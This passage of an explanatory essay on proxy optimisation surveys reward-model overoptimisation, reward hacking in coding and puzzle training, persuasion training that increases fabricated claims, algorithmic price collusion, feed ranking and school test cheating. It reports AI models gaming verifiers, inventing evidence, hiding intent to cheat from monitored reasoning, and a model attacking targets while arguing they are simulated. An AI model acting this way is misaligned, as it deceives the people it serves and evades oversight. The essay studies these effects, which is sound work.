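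The researchers picked that excerpt for clarity, so it does not show how often the model behaved this way. They also relied heavily on the reasoning that models wrote down, which may not reflect what caused their actions. Every scenario involved cybersecurity, where finding a way round obstacles is the skill being tested, so Mythos 5 might be less persistent in other tasks, such as booking a restaurant.

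### What would settle the question

One sign that a system has an aim is that the aim persists across contexts. Knowing the aim should help predict what the system does on different kinds of task, including when it has no reason to suspect a test. In Vaid's experiments, the effect of having seen an accepted cheat mostly disappeared when a fresh agent took over. Mythos 5's attacks recurred across many scenarios, but the scenarios were all similar. Persistence also comes in degrees, as Lee and McShea found with bacteria, so it would be useful to measure how far an aim extends as well as whether it exists.

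A system with an aim should also find another route when one is blocked, and researchers need to show that the trained system finds that route itself. Vaid cites an experiment in which Bowen Baker and colleagues penalised agents during training if their written reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. Under strong optimisation, the agents kept cheating but stopped revealing their intention. This was a new route to the same reward, but the agents found it only through further training, so the persistence may have come from the training process, as it probably would have with the boat. To test the agents themselves, researchers would have to stop training them, block their usual method of cheating and leave open another that they had never used.

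The third test is whether researchers can find the aim inside the model and change the model's behaviour by editing that aim. Researchers could combine all three tests on a small scale in Sokoban. Suppose they trained an agent only on puzzles in which every target lay beside a red wall, then moved the targets elsewhere. The agent might still push its boxes to the red walls. If probes found routes to those walls inside the model, if the routes changed to avoid new obstacles, and if erasing them sent the boxes elsewhere, the agent would have an unintended goal by every standard discussed so far. If it instead pushed its boxes in the usual direction and got stuck on the first obstacle, it would have only a habit.

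Language models are much harder to interpret. As a first step, Vaid used a probe trained to detect when Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, had been told that cheating was allowed. The scale ran from 0 for a model working alone to 1 for a model told that it could cheat. The model scored 0.49 after seeing an accepted cheat and 0.35 after seeing the same cheat without labels. The margins of error overlapped, and the probe detected something closer to permission than to a goal.

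For Mythos 5, researchers could look for internal activity that is present both when the model prepares an attack and when it argues that its target is simulated, and that fades when an instruction stops the model. If suppressing this activity ended both the attacks and the bad arguments without making the model worse at permitted hacking, that would be good evidence that a single aim drives both. If each behaviour needed a separate correction, a collection of bad habits would be the better explanation.

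## Whether more optimisation makes side effects worse

Christiano's argument that tolerable proxies eventually go bad depends on how further optimisation affects what the proxy is meant to measure. Suppose a research council funds the applications that score highest on some measure, and chooses from a larger pile every year. The true merit of the winners might keep rising, though more slowly than their scores. It might level off, in which case enlarging the pile wastes effort but does no damage. Or it might fall, in which case the council would fund better research by choosing from a smaller pile. The gap between score and merit widens in all three cases, so evidence of a growing gap is not enough to show which one is happening.

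### Ordinary errors and rare huge ones

Which of these happens depends partly on the errors in the measure. If merit and error are independent and follow bell curves of equal spread, the winners' merit is on average half as far above the mean as their scores, as it was for the lucky exam candidates. If the error has twice the spread of merit, the fraction is a fifth. Harder selection still raises the winners' average merit, but only by a fifth of the rise in their scores.

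Now suppose the scores are exactly right, except that one application in a thousand contains a typing mistake that adds between 0 and 1,000 points to its score. If merit averages 0 and a typical application is about 1 point from that average, the expected merit of the top-scoring application is roughly as follows.

| Applications compared | Bell-curve error | Rare typing mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
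| 100 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| 10,000 | 2.7 | 0.0 |

Among 10,000 applications, about ten contain a mistake. The one with the largest mistake wins, and it has no more merit than one chosen at random. A council that tested both measures on a hundred applications would have preferred the measure that later failed.

Statisticians call errors heavy-tailed if the chance of an extreme value shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve. (Mistakes capped at 1,000 points are not strictly heavy-tailed, but at this scale they act as if they were.) In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) examined what such errors would do to language models. Companies often train these models against a reward model, a program that has learned from people's choices to predict which of two answers they would prefer. They also penalise the language model for moving far from its starting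 point, hoping that the reward model is reliable on familiar kinds of answer. The usual measure of distance is the KL divergence, a sum over all possible answers:

KL = sum of (new probability) × log(new probability / old probability)

A model that always gave an answer it used to give once in a thousand times would have moved log 1,000, or about 6.9.

Kwa and colleagues proved that this penalty can fail completely when the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed. Suppose that the starting model gives a certain worthless answer once in a million times, and that the reward model mistakenly scores it at 10,000. A model that gives this answer once in a thousand times, and otherwise behaves as before, raises its average score by about 10 without becoming more useful. Its distance from the starting model, as the penalty measures it, is only about 0.006. Kwa and colleagues proved that such models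 exist, but not that training will find them. They also proved that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, and true value has no upper limit, relaxing the penalty lets true value rise without limit.

Kwa and colleagues then measured the scores of two open reward models, which mostly looked light-tailed, although one test was ambiguous. That suggests the errors are light-tailed too, but they doubt that the errors are independent of value, and independence matters a great deal. For example, a score might be exact for very good and very bad applications and noisy only for middling ones, with noise that follows a bell curve centred on zero. The very highest scores would still nearly all belong to middling applications, because those are common and only they can be overrated. Capping the scores would remove extreme errors, but it works poorly where true value is heavy-tailed.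 A trading program with capped rewards would have no incentive to limit a loss to a million pounds rather than a billion.

### A curve that rises and falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the best-known measurements of what happens in practice. They used models from the time of GPT-3. Human judgements would have cost too much, so a large reward model played the part of the people and smaller ones, trained on its verdicts, served as proxies. In the simplest experiments a language model wrote n answers to a question and the proxy picked its favourite. As n grew, the large model's opinion of the chosen answers rose and then fell, following the curve

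true reward = d(α − βd)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. The number α gives the rate of improvement at the beginning, and β gives the speed at which the proxy goes wrong. If α is 1 and β is 0.1, true reward peaks at 2.5 when d is 5. By d = 10 the whole gain has gone, and any further optimisation leaves people worse off than if nobody had optimised at all.

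Those values make the arithmetic easy, but reaching d = 5 would require choosing among about 200 billion answers. Gao and colleagues stopped at 60,000, where d is about 3.2. They settled on the formula after seeing results only up to 1,000 answers, and its predictions still held at 60,000.

Bell-curve noise alone cannot make true reward fall, so Gao and colleagues attributed the fall mainly to the proxies misjudging answers unlike those they had been trained on. Larger proxies went wrong more slowly, and more training data also helped. Using a larger language model to write the answers did not make the problem worse, although they tried only two sizes. Their judge was a program, so the experiments leave out any difference between its scores and what people would have wanted.

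### Later models and other kinds of training

The models behind that curve are long obsolete, but later work has found the same pattern. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports a similar rise and fall in methods that train on people's preferences without a separate reward model. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes the pattern as remarkably consistent across methods and model sizes.

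Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the 2022 set-up with newer models and asked how the best achievable result depends on the amount of preference data. They found that it grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises that square root by only about 40%. In their theory, optimising beyond a limit set by the amount of data brings no further improvement.

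Their mathematics helps to explain when true value falls instead of levelling off. It implies that if a proxy rates every answer at its expected worth, given the data, optimising harder never lowers expected true value, though the gain stops growing. Expected true value falls only if the proxy is more confident about some answers than its data justify. Real reward models are often overconfident in this way, and the mathematics suggests that this overconfidence causes the damage, not optimisation as such.

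Much current training replaces the reward model with an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) used puzzles in which a model sees some trains going east and others going west, and has to find a rule that separates them, such as "trains with a red car go east". A loose check accepts anything that labels the trains correctly, including a bare list of the eastbound ones. A stricter check renames the trains first, so that a rule still works but a list does not. The researchers trained two copies of a model, one with each check. For the copy trained with the loose check, a gap between its scores on the two checks opened midway through training and kept widening. For the other copy, the gap stayed near zero. GPT-5-mini also cheated more when it reasoned more, giving 0 listed answers at low reasoning effort,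 32 at medium and 84 at high.

A widening gap doesn't show what happened to the real skill. *Countdown-Code* (2026) is more informative because it tracked true reward while models learned to cheat on programming problems. When cheating began, true reward levelled off in two models and dropped in two others. Optimising for the same faulty target can therefore waste effort in some systems and damage the real skill in others.

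Making models more capable also has mixed effects. In *SpecBench* (2026), a test of long programming jobs, all the models scored about equally well on the tests they could see, but the more capable ones did much better on hidden tests, so the gap between their two scores was smaller. But the gap grew with the size of the job. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) similarly found more cheating on longer chains of tasks. If companies give models bigger jobs each time the models improve, the two effects will work against each other, and nobody has measured which is stronger in ordinary use.

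### Moloch's Bargain

These experiments mostly concern puzzles and code. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) studied a setting closer to an institution. They trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win customers, votes and attention. The models wrote sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign speeches from the biographies of real candidates, and social media posts from news articles. GPT-4o-mini played an audience of 20 characters, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*.

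For each item, a model wrote two messages, the audience chose one, and training reinforced the chosen message. A second method also trained the model to predict the audience's comments. El and Zou then compared each trained model with its untrained version, using GPT-4o to check for deception. The second method produced these results.

| Task | Model | Share won above 50% (points) | Messages flagged before | Messages flagged after |
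|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 0.5 | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 5.9 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Votes | Qwen | 3.0 | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Votes | Llama | 4.9 | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Attention | Qwen | 7.5 | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Attention | Llama | 2.4 | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Flagged messages became more common in five of the six cases. Populist language in the speeches and encouragement of unsafe behaviour in the posts also increased. This happened even though the models had instructions to stay true to the product description, the biography or the facts. One trained model advertised a watch case as soft, flexible silicone when the description did not mention silicone.

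The paper's abstract makes these changes sound larger than they are. It compares a 7.5 per cent gain in engagement with a 188.6 per cent increase in disinformation, but the first figure is in percentage points and the second is a relative increase, equal to about three extra posts containing disinformation in every hundred. The other two headline comparisons combine results from different training runs. The run that gained 6.3 points in sales raised misrepresentation by 5.7 per cent, not the 14 per cent given in the abstract. Combining runs can also understate a side effect, since the run with the largest gain in votes raised disinformation by 26 per cent and the abstract gives 22.

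The measures of deception are a more serious weakness. For speeches and posts, El and Zou asked GPT-4o whether the text contained any number or quantitative claim missing from the source. This test would count a correct mention of the 50 states as disinformation if the source didn't include it, but would miss an invented endorsement. For sales pitches, they asked whether the text recommended, justified or played down conduct that would probably be unfair or deceptive, not whether its claims matched the product. They checked 20 examples for each measure by hand and mostly agreed with GPT-4o, but that shows only that it answered the questions properly. Twenty examples are also too few to check a measure of rare events. When GPT-4o flags about one pitch in a hundred, a false alarm rate of 1 per cent could account for nearly all the flags.

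The results were weaker with a second audience, described by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. The models gained at least as much on average. Misrepresentation and populism rose again, but election disinformation did not change on average and unsafe encouragement fell slightly.

El and Zou tested the sales pitches of one trained Llama model on people. Participants preferred its pitch to the untrained model's in 520 of 925 choices, or 56 per cent, close to the result with the simulated audience. Only 38 people made those choices, about 49 products, so the evidence is less precise than 925 independent answers would be. The result shows that what the model learned from a simulated audience also worked on people, but not that the false claims were what persuaded them. Training made Qwen's sales pitches more deceptive but barely increased how often they were chosen.

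This need not be a proxy failure for the seller. If an invented detail sells more watch cases, the model has done what its owner wanted, and the harm falls on the buyer. A measure that tracked profit perfectly would not prevent this, so it is a different problem from the falling curve. The seller will notice only if customers return the goods, complain or stop coming back.

### Counting fabricated evidence

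Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, found a better way to count falsehoods, using records of trials at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. One model played a prosecutor with a fixed list of evidence, and another played a juror. Training rewarded the prosecutor only for moving the juror towards conviction. Anything the prosecutor presented as evidence counted as a fabrication if it did not follow from the list. Facing a stubborn juror, the prosecutor made about one fabrication per trial at first and more than six after 100 rounds of training. It also became worse at recognising its own fabrications when asked about them.

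The AI judge that did the counting was the same model that played the juror. There was also no defence lawyer to answer the prosecutor, though real courts rely on one to expose invented evidence. Even so, a badly worded question would not easily explain a rise from one to six, and the rise supports the direction of El and Zou's result.

The experiment also suggests why instructions to be truthful did so little. When Wei and colleagues told the prosecutor which tactics were acceptable, it used fewer forbidden ones at first, but the benefit faded as training went on. Penalising each forbidden tactic worked better, cutting their number by more than half, but persuasiveness then rose by only about a quarter, compared with three quarters or more in training without penalties. Starting from honest examples written by a stronger model improved this trade-off. A company that cared about honesty could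 therefore make its system much more honest, but would lose some success to a rival that did not.

More training does not always produce more lying. In *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), the rate of deception rose by 2 percentage points after 50 steps of training for business results, too little to distinguish from chance. That run was half as long as the one in the trial experiment, so it may have ended before deception increased. Alternatively, the reward may have given less incentive to lie.

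### Stopping early and grading better

If true value rises before it falls, one can stop optimising near the peak. Most of the benefit comes early. On the illustrative curve, stopping at d = 3 gives 2.1, or 84 per cent of the maximum, after comparing about 22,000 answers instead of the 200 billion needed to reach the maximum. Continuing past the peak to d = 7 also gives 2.1, but requires vastly more comparisons. Gao and colleagues found that penalising distance from the starting model had much the same effect as stopping early and did not make any given distance safer.

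Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) make the strongest case for limiting optimisation in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. They proved that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable system pursuing a fixed objective about outcomes will do worse than one acting without any information, unless people specify what they want in impractical detail. The proof assumes that learning the worth of one outcome reveals little or nothing about the worth of most others. This is a demanding assumption, because people can usually generalise between outcomes, and so can language models. Marklund and colleagues allow for some generalisation by grouping similar outcomes, and argue that the difficulty remains. They also proved that a limited amount of optimisation can be better than none, which they call Goldilocks' Law, but this result doesn't provide a way to find the right amount.

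In practice, the best point to stop optimising is hard to find, because the proxy's score usually keeps rising after true value has peaked. Somebody has to check true value separately, then stop while every visible number is still improving. A laboratory can do that, but it is harder for a company whose investors see only those numbers, and harder still if its rivals keep optimising.

Better graders may allow optimisation to run longer, as the strict check on the train puzzles did. Where nobody can write such a check, making the learned tricks visible may help. In *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, Biddulph and Carroll (2026) optimised a model's written instructions instead of its weights. The optimised instructions described the cheating in plain language, so the researchers could delete those passages and keep most of the legitimate improvement. Better grading often reduces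 cheating without eliminating it, though. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a better reward and a larger model each reduced cheating, but the best combination still left it at 11.9 per cent.

Some newer systems also behave well after heavy training. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* found almost no cheating in the Claude 4.5 models, GPT-4o and Gemini Flash, and more in models such as o3, whose makers had relied mainly on reinforcement learning. Anthropic's newest models rarely attacked outsiders in the UK institute's simulations, while successive OpenAI models did so more often. OpenAI's own records also show cheating increasing during training. These comparisons are evidence against a simple rule that more optimisation means more misconduct. They do not show that optimisation is harmless, because the better-behaved models were also trained to be honest and safe, and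 some may have recognised that they were being tested.

### An experiment on real purchases

Researchers could learn more by varying only the amount of optimisation for one model on one task, and assessing true value with a measure that training never used. In the sales task, they could train copies of a model for one, two, four, eight and sixteen rounds, then let people buy the products and decide after receiving them whether to keep them. If the number of products kept rises along with sales, more optimisation is helping buyers. If sales rise and the number kept stays flat, the extra persuasion is mostly waste. If the number kept falls, a less optimised model would have served buyers better. Repeating the experiment with a grader that checks every claim against the product would show how much of any fall comes from the grading.

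The researchers would have to examine the top-scoring pitches most closely, since rare large errors barely change an average but are concentrated among the highest scores. They would also have to continue for months, because after a few bad purchases people may stop believing any product description, including the honest ones. Counting returned watch cases would not measure that loss of trust.

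## What feeds, pricing software and performance targets have done to institutions

A slow loss of trust, such as dishonest product descriptions might cause, is hard to study in a laboratory. But social media feeds, pricing software and official targets have affected large populations for years, and researchers have measured many of their side effects. The results also help to distinguish harm to people from institutional erosion. Drivers who overpay for petrol are harmed, but the petrol market has eroded only if shopping around no longer makes stations compete.

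### Facebook's new objective

In January 2018 Facebook changed the objective of its News Feed, the ranked list of posts that each user sees. Mosseri (2018) announced in *Bringing People Closer Together* that the company would predict which posts would start conversations between friends and rank those posts higher. Publishers and businesses would get less space. Facebook would also keep demoting posts that goaded people into commenting, so it had foreseen at least one way of gaming the new objective.

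Facebook had to measure conversation to optimise for it, so it gave posts points for each interaction. Hagey and Horwitz (2021) described the scoring from internal documents in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*. A like earned one point, an emoji reaction five and a significant comment 30, with adjustments for how the people involved knew each other. Ten people quarrelling in the comments could therefore add as much to a post's score as 300 people liking it.

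The change achieved part of what Facebook wanted. People spent less time on the site, as the company had predicted, but the decline in comments slowed and tests mostly showed more people visiting each day. Users found posts from close friends more meaningful. But many told Facebook that summer that their feeds had got worse, and its researchers concluded that the harm from the weight on comments and reshares outweighed the benefits of the rest of the change. The head of the online publisher BuzzFeed complained that a divisive post about white people had drawn 16,000 comments while articles on animals and self-care did poorly. He said his staff felt pressure "to make bad content or underperform".

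The complaints from political parties matter more for institutions. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80 per cent negative because of the new ranking. Spanish parties said that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. Some European parties told Facebook that they had shifted their policies to do better on the platform. Parties are supposed to turn what voters want into programmes, so if these accounts are right, a scoring formula interfered with that work.

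Outside data only partly support this account. In a Washington Post report carried by Stars and Stripes (2021), the analyst Dominik Batorski found that Polish parties' negative posts became more likely to be widely shared after 2018. But of the two main parties, Civic Platform had already become more negative in 2015, after losing elections, and Law and Justice became more positive on its main page after the change. Batorski looked only at official pages, and much of the political fighting happened elsewhere. Outsiders cannot check the 80 per cent estimate because Facebook's researchers did not name the party that reported it.

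In the United States, a study described in Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say* found that by the first half of 2019, shares of local Republican parties' posts had doubled relative to shares of local Democratic parties' posts, although the Democrats posted more often. The researchers thought Facebook's 2018 algorithm change might have caused this but could not be sure.

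Publishers also lost readers. In the first half of 2018, traffic fell by 12 per cent at ABC News, 13 per cent at BuzzFeed, 46 per cent at Breitbart and 53 per cent at Topix, a site known for local forums. These were losses to organisations, and traffic figures do not measure whether the press as an institution lost capacity, which would mean fewer reporters finding things out or the public learning less from them.

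Facebook's staff found a partial remedy. In early tests, giving less weight to how far a post was likely to spread through reshares reduced false content. The company made this change for posts about health and civic matters in spring 2020, but its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, was unwilling to extend it if doing so noticeably reduced the number of interactions. Later that year, Facebook cut the weight of an angry reaction to zero. By then it had known about the problem for about two years, and it had been slow to act mainly because the remedy conflicted with its goal of increasing interactions.

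### What an engagement ranking selects

Internal memos cannot show how much of a feed's anger comes from the ranking and how much from the people a user follows. To separate the two, Milli, Carroll and colleagues recruited 806 Twitter users in February 2023 for *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023). They collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each user and the ten newest tweets from accounts that user followed. The users then rated all the tweets in random order without knowing which list each came from.

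Tweets chosen by the ranking expressed 0.24 standard deviations more hostility towards the reader's political opponents. (A standard deviation measures how widely results spread. On a bell curve, a rise of 0.24 would move a result from the middle to above about 60% of the others.) They also expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations overall and 0.75 among political tweets. Users felt somewhat worse about the other side after reading the chosen tweets.

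Twitter ranked tweets by predicted engagement, a proxy for what users want to see. Users rated the tweets this ranking selected slightly higher overall than tweets in time order, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they rated the political tweets it selected, which matter most for public debate, 0.18 standard deviations lower.

Milli and colleagues simulated ranking posts by what users say they want, and anger and hostility fell. But nearly all the fall in hostility came from showing fewer attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. Users' preferences may therefore be a good guide to what they will enjoy but not to what they need to hear in a democracy. But the simulation had only about 20 tweets per person to choose from, and a platform with millions might find civil posts from opponents that people would welcome.

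### Four experiments on users' feeds

A feed can select hostile posts without making anyone more hostile for long. Four teams tested this by changing people's feeds. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) worked with Facebook's owner, Meta, to put some users' feeds in chronological order during the 2020 US election (*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*). Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used a browser extension to move hostile political posts up or down on X (formerly Twitter) (*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*). Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid people to switch X's algorithm on or off (*The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*). Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested five rankings designed to favour constructive posts or add reliable news (*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*).

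All four measured affective polarisation, which is roughly how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other. The degrees in the table are points on a warmth scale from 0 to 100.

| Experiment | Change | Length | Effect on attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | Facebook and Instagram put into time order | 3 months | No significant change |
| Piccardi and colleagues | Hostile posts moved down on X | 7 days | 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party |
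| Piccardi and colleagues | Hostile posts added on X | 7 days | 2.5 degrees colder towards the other party |
| Gauthier and colleagues | X's algorithm switched on | 7 weeks | Views on policy and news 0.12 standard deviations more conservative; polarisation unchanged |
| Gauthier and colleagues | X's algorithm switched off | 7 weeks | No significant change |
| Stray and colleagues | Constructive posts or news favoured on Facebook, Reddit and X | 6 months | Polarisation down 0.027 standard deviations |

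The first and last rows disagree less than they seem to. *New research on social media during the 2020 election, and my predictions* reports that the standard errors for attitudes in the 2020 experiments were 0.01 standard deviations or more, so the researchers could not have distinguished an effect much below 0.02 from no effect. The 0.027 that Stray and colleagues found is close to that limit, and would move someone in the queue of 100 by about one place. Both experiments are compatible with a small effect over a few months, but neither supports a large one.

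The experiments also removed different content. *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (Center for Social Media and Politics, 2023) reports that a time-ordered Facebook feed contained 43 per cent less uncivil content, but 15 per cent more political content and 69 per cent more content from untrustworthy sources. The effects of these changes might have cancelled one another out. Piccardi and colleagues instead targeted only posts that a language model judged to express at least four of eight attitudes, such as support for political violence or opposition to cooperation between the parties. Such posts made up about a tenth of participants' feeds, and moving them down cut exposure to them by 91 per cent. The size of the benefit was still uncertain, plausibly between 0.2 and 4.1 degrees.

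Facebook's normal feed was unusual in late 2020. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that Meta made 63 emergency changes around the election to limit misinformation. They estimated that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24 per cent during the period. The algorithm that showed much less news from untrustworthy sources than a chronological feed was therefore partly temporary. According to Courthouse News, Meta replied that it had been open about the measures. The criticism applies mainly to the finding about misinformation, since less misinformation in the comparison feed does not by itself explain why attitudes stayed the same.

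Switching an algorithm off may also fail to undo its effects. About a quarter of the participants in the experiment by Gauthier and colleagues had been using X's chronological feed. Those assigned to the algorithmic feed began to follow more conservative activists, and were 7.4 percentage points less likely to view Ukraine's president positively than those who stayed on the chronological feed. People who switched the algorithm off kept following the accounts they had found through it. Nearly everyone in the 2020 experiments had used an algorithmic feed for years, so turning it off for three months might have been too late to reverse its influence.

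That explanation is plausible, but it is based on about 1,200 people who had deliberately avoided the algorithm before the experiment. They may have differed from other users in ways the researchers could not measure. Views also seemed to change mainly among Republicans and independents, and the change depended on what X was promoting in the summer of 2023.

None of these designs could have detected what the Polish party described, because an experiment that randomises individual users does not vary the posts that parties and newspapers supply. Suppose a party makes 80 per cent of its posts negative because a ranking rewards attacks. Supporters who see its posts in time order receive the same attacks as users of the ranked feed, so comparing the two groups would show little difference, even if the ranking had caused the whole change.

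### Public debate as an institution

Another of the 2020 trials, in which Meta removed all reshared posts from some users' feeds, included measurements that bear more directly on institutions. According to *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023), the change had no detectable effect on trust in the media, confidence in political institutions or belief that the election was legitimate. It did reduce participants' knowledge of the news, because reshares had carried a good deal of reliable reporting as well as unreliable material.

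Stray and colleagues found that their rankings raised people's trust in others by 1.7 points on a 100-point scale. They found no effect on support for partisan violence or on knowledge of the news, even though one ranking added enough news to make up as much as 15 per cent of the feed. But the study measured opinions and quiz scores, and a parliament could work badly while public confidence in it held steady.

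The clearest institutional side effect in the X experiment was on the reach of the press. News organisations supplied about 27 per cent of the posts people saw in the chronological feed but 11 per cent in the algorithmic feed, while political activists' share rose from 22 to 27 per cent. A newspaper that loses most of its place in the feed can report as well as before, but fewer people will see its reporting. Gauthier and colleagues did not test whether participants became less informed as a result.

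A platform can adopt better rankings without losing much of its users' time. In the six-month trial, time on Facebook fell by about 22 seconds a day and time on Reddit by 12, but time on X rose by 19, so X's own ranking was evidently not the best available even for keeping people on the site. Users reported slightly worse experiences, especially with added news or posts that challenged political stereotypes. The researchers could reach only desktop computers, so a change across all of a platform's users might have larger effects, good or bad.

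### How pricing programs can learn to keep prices high

The main doubt about feeds is whether a measurable side effect harms an institution. Pricing software raises a different form of this doubt, because competition law depends on finding an agreement between firms, and programs may be able to keep prices high without one.

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Emilio Calvano, Giacomo Calzolari and colleagues showed how this could happen in a simulated market. Two firms each used a simple learning program to choose among 15 prices. Each program based its choice only on the prices both firms had charged in the previous round, so it could face 15 × 15 = 225 situations. It kept an estimate of the long-run profit from charging each price in each situation.

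In each round, the program usually chose the price with the highest estimate, but sometimes picked one at random to learn more. It then updated the estimate for the price it had used:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit now + δ × best estimate for the next situation)

Here α sets how quickly the program learns, and δ, a number below 1, sets how much later profit counts. A price cut raises profit now, but if the rival tends to respond with its own cut, the next situation is less profitable, and the program's estimate for cutting gradually falls. Both programs made random choices less often over time and eventually settled into fixed habits.

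Those habits usually kept prices well above the competitive level. On a scale where 0 is the profit from ordinary competition and 1 is a monopolist's profit, the two programs' profits were mostly between 0.7 and 0.9. Nobody had told them to cooperate, and they had no way to communicate except through their prices.

To find out what kept prices high, the researchers forced one program to cut its price for a single round. The other program then cut its price too. Both gradually raised their prices again, returning to the original levels within several rounds. This response nearly always made the first cut unprofitable. Suppose each firm earns 10 a week at high prices, and undercutting earns 14 in the first week. If the rival's response reduces the firm's profits to 5, 7 and 9 over the next three weeks, the firm makes 35 over four weeks instead of the 40 it would have made by leaving its price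 alone.

The programs' return to high prices is a form of persistence, and it happened too quickly for new learning to explain it. In this respect, the programs are better evidence of goal-directed behaviour than the boat agent. But they used responses stored in advance and did no searching of their own, so Hubinger and colleagues would class them with the bottle cap. High prices were also a means to profit, the objective their owners had chosen, so society, rather than the owners, had reason to call the result unintended.

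A simulation this simple may not show how pricing programs would behave in real markets. The programs needed about 850,000 rounds on average for their strategies to stabilise. That is more than 2,300 years of daily price changes, or about 19 months of changes every minute. A company could shorten this by training its program in a simulated market first. But when Nicolas Eschenbaum and colleagues paired trained programs with rivals they had not trained against, the high prices broke down, because each program had adapted to one particular partner. Having more competitors also helped customers. In the original experiments, the programs' profits fell to 0.64 on the same scale with three firms and 0.56 with four.

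### Petrol stations and language models

Germany's petrol market provided a real-world test of pricing software. Since 2013 petrol stations there have had to report price changes to the authorities almost immediately, which gives drivers and researchers the data but also makes it easy for software to track rivals' prices. Pricing software became widely available in about 2017. Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark and colleagues did not know which stations had bought it, so they looked for stations that suddenly began to change prices more often, in smaller steps and with quicker responses to rivals.

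The 2020 version of *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* found that adopting pricing software raised petrol stations' margins by about 9 per cent on average, but only at stations with competitors nearby. Where two stations competed, margins rose by 28 per cent if both adopted the software and did not rise if only one did. The increase began about a year after both had adopted it, which suggests that the programs took time to learn.

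Better demand forecasting alone does not easily explain this pattern, since it should also help a station with no rivals. But the evidence is indirect, because the researchers inferred who had adopted the software and could not see how it worked. Stations also choose when to adopt, perhaps because they expect conditions to change, so the researchers relied on decisions made at the brand's headquarters, which should depend less on conditions at any one station. The increase is small for a driver. If a station's margin is 8 cents a litre, a rise of 28 per cent adds a little over 2 cents a litre.

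Language models may need much less practice. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer asked copies of GPT-4 to set prices in a market like Calvano's. Each copy received the history of prices and profits and wrote notes for later use. Within a few hundred rounds, the models were charging more than the competitive price. They often wrote in these notes that they wanted to avoid a price war.

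The wording of the instructions affected prices considerably. Models that were also reminded that undercutting a rival usually sells more goods set lower prices, though still above the competitive level. A shop owner could choose either wording without knowing how it would affect the market. GPT-4 is now old, and real shops have more than a handful of rivals and products, so the experiment is better evidence that models can keep prices above the competitive level than of how often they do.

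### The RealPage case

RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. In August 2024 the US Department of Justice and eight states sued the company, alleging that competing landlords gave it confidential lease data, which its software used to recommend rents to all of them. RealPage denied breaking the law and pointed out that landlords could reject its recommendations.

Economists have found both benefits and harm in such software. Sophie Calder-Wang and Gi Heung Kim reported that buildings using it raised rents faster in booms but also cut them faster in slumps, which helps to fill empty flats. In that respect, rents reflected supply and demand more closely. They also estimated that coordination through the software added about $25 a month to the average affected rent. In December 2024, the White House Council of Economic Advisers put the increase at about $70 a month.

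The Department of Justice announced a proposed settlement with RealPage in November 2025. The company agreed that its software would stop using competing landlords' confidential data to recommend rents, and would be trained on such data only if it was at least a year old. RealPage also agreed to redesign features that discouraged rent cuts and to accept a court-appointed monitor. It admitted no wrongdoing. By then, more than two dozen landlords had agreed to pay over $140 million to settle related claims by tenants.

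The settlement suggests that competition law can still restrain programs that pool secrets, because prosecutors can act against a shared adviser and shared data. The law would not reach Calvano's programs, which had no common supplier and used only public prices. If high prices set this way spread, tenants and drivers would lose money and competition law would lose part of its ability to protect them. The law would weaken without any change to the statute, the courts or the number of firms, so this would closely fit the definition of institutional erosion. The German results make it a reasonable worry, but nobody has measured how much of the economy it affects.

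### Test scores in American schools

Public services have the longest record of the three, which includes both the largest proven benefits and plain fraud. In 1996 Chicago began holding back pupils who scored badly on standardised tests and putting weak schools on probation. In *Rotten Apples*, Brian Jacob and Steven Levitt (2003) searched years of answer sheets for two signs that a teacher or administrator had altered them: class scores that jumped one year and fell back the next, and blocks of identical answers from many pupils, especially on hard questions.

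They estimated that serious cheating took place in at least 4 to 5 per cent of primary school classrooms each year, and that it increased when incentives became stronger. The city then retested about 120 classrooms under supervision. Scores in the suspected classrooms fell by more than a year's worth of learning. Classrooms that had made large gains without suspicious answers kept nearly all of those gains.

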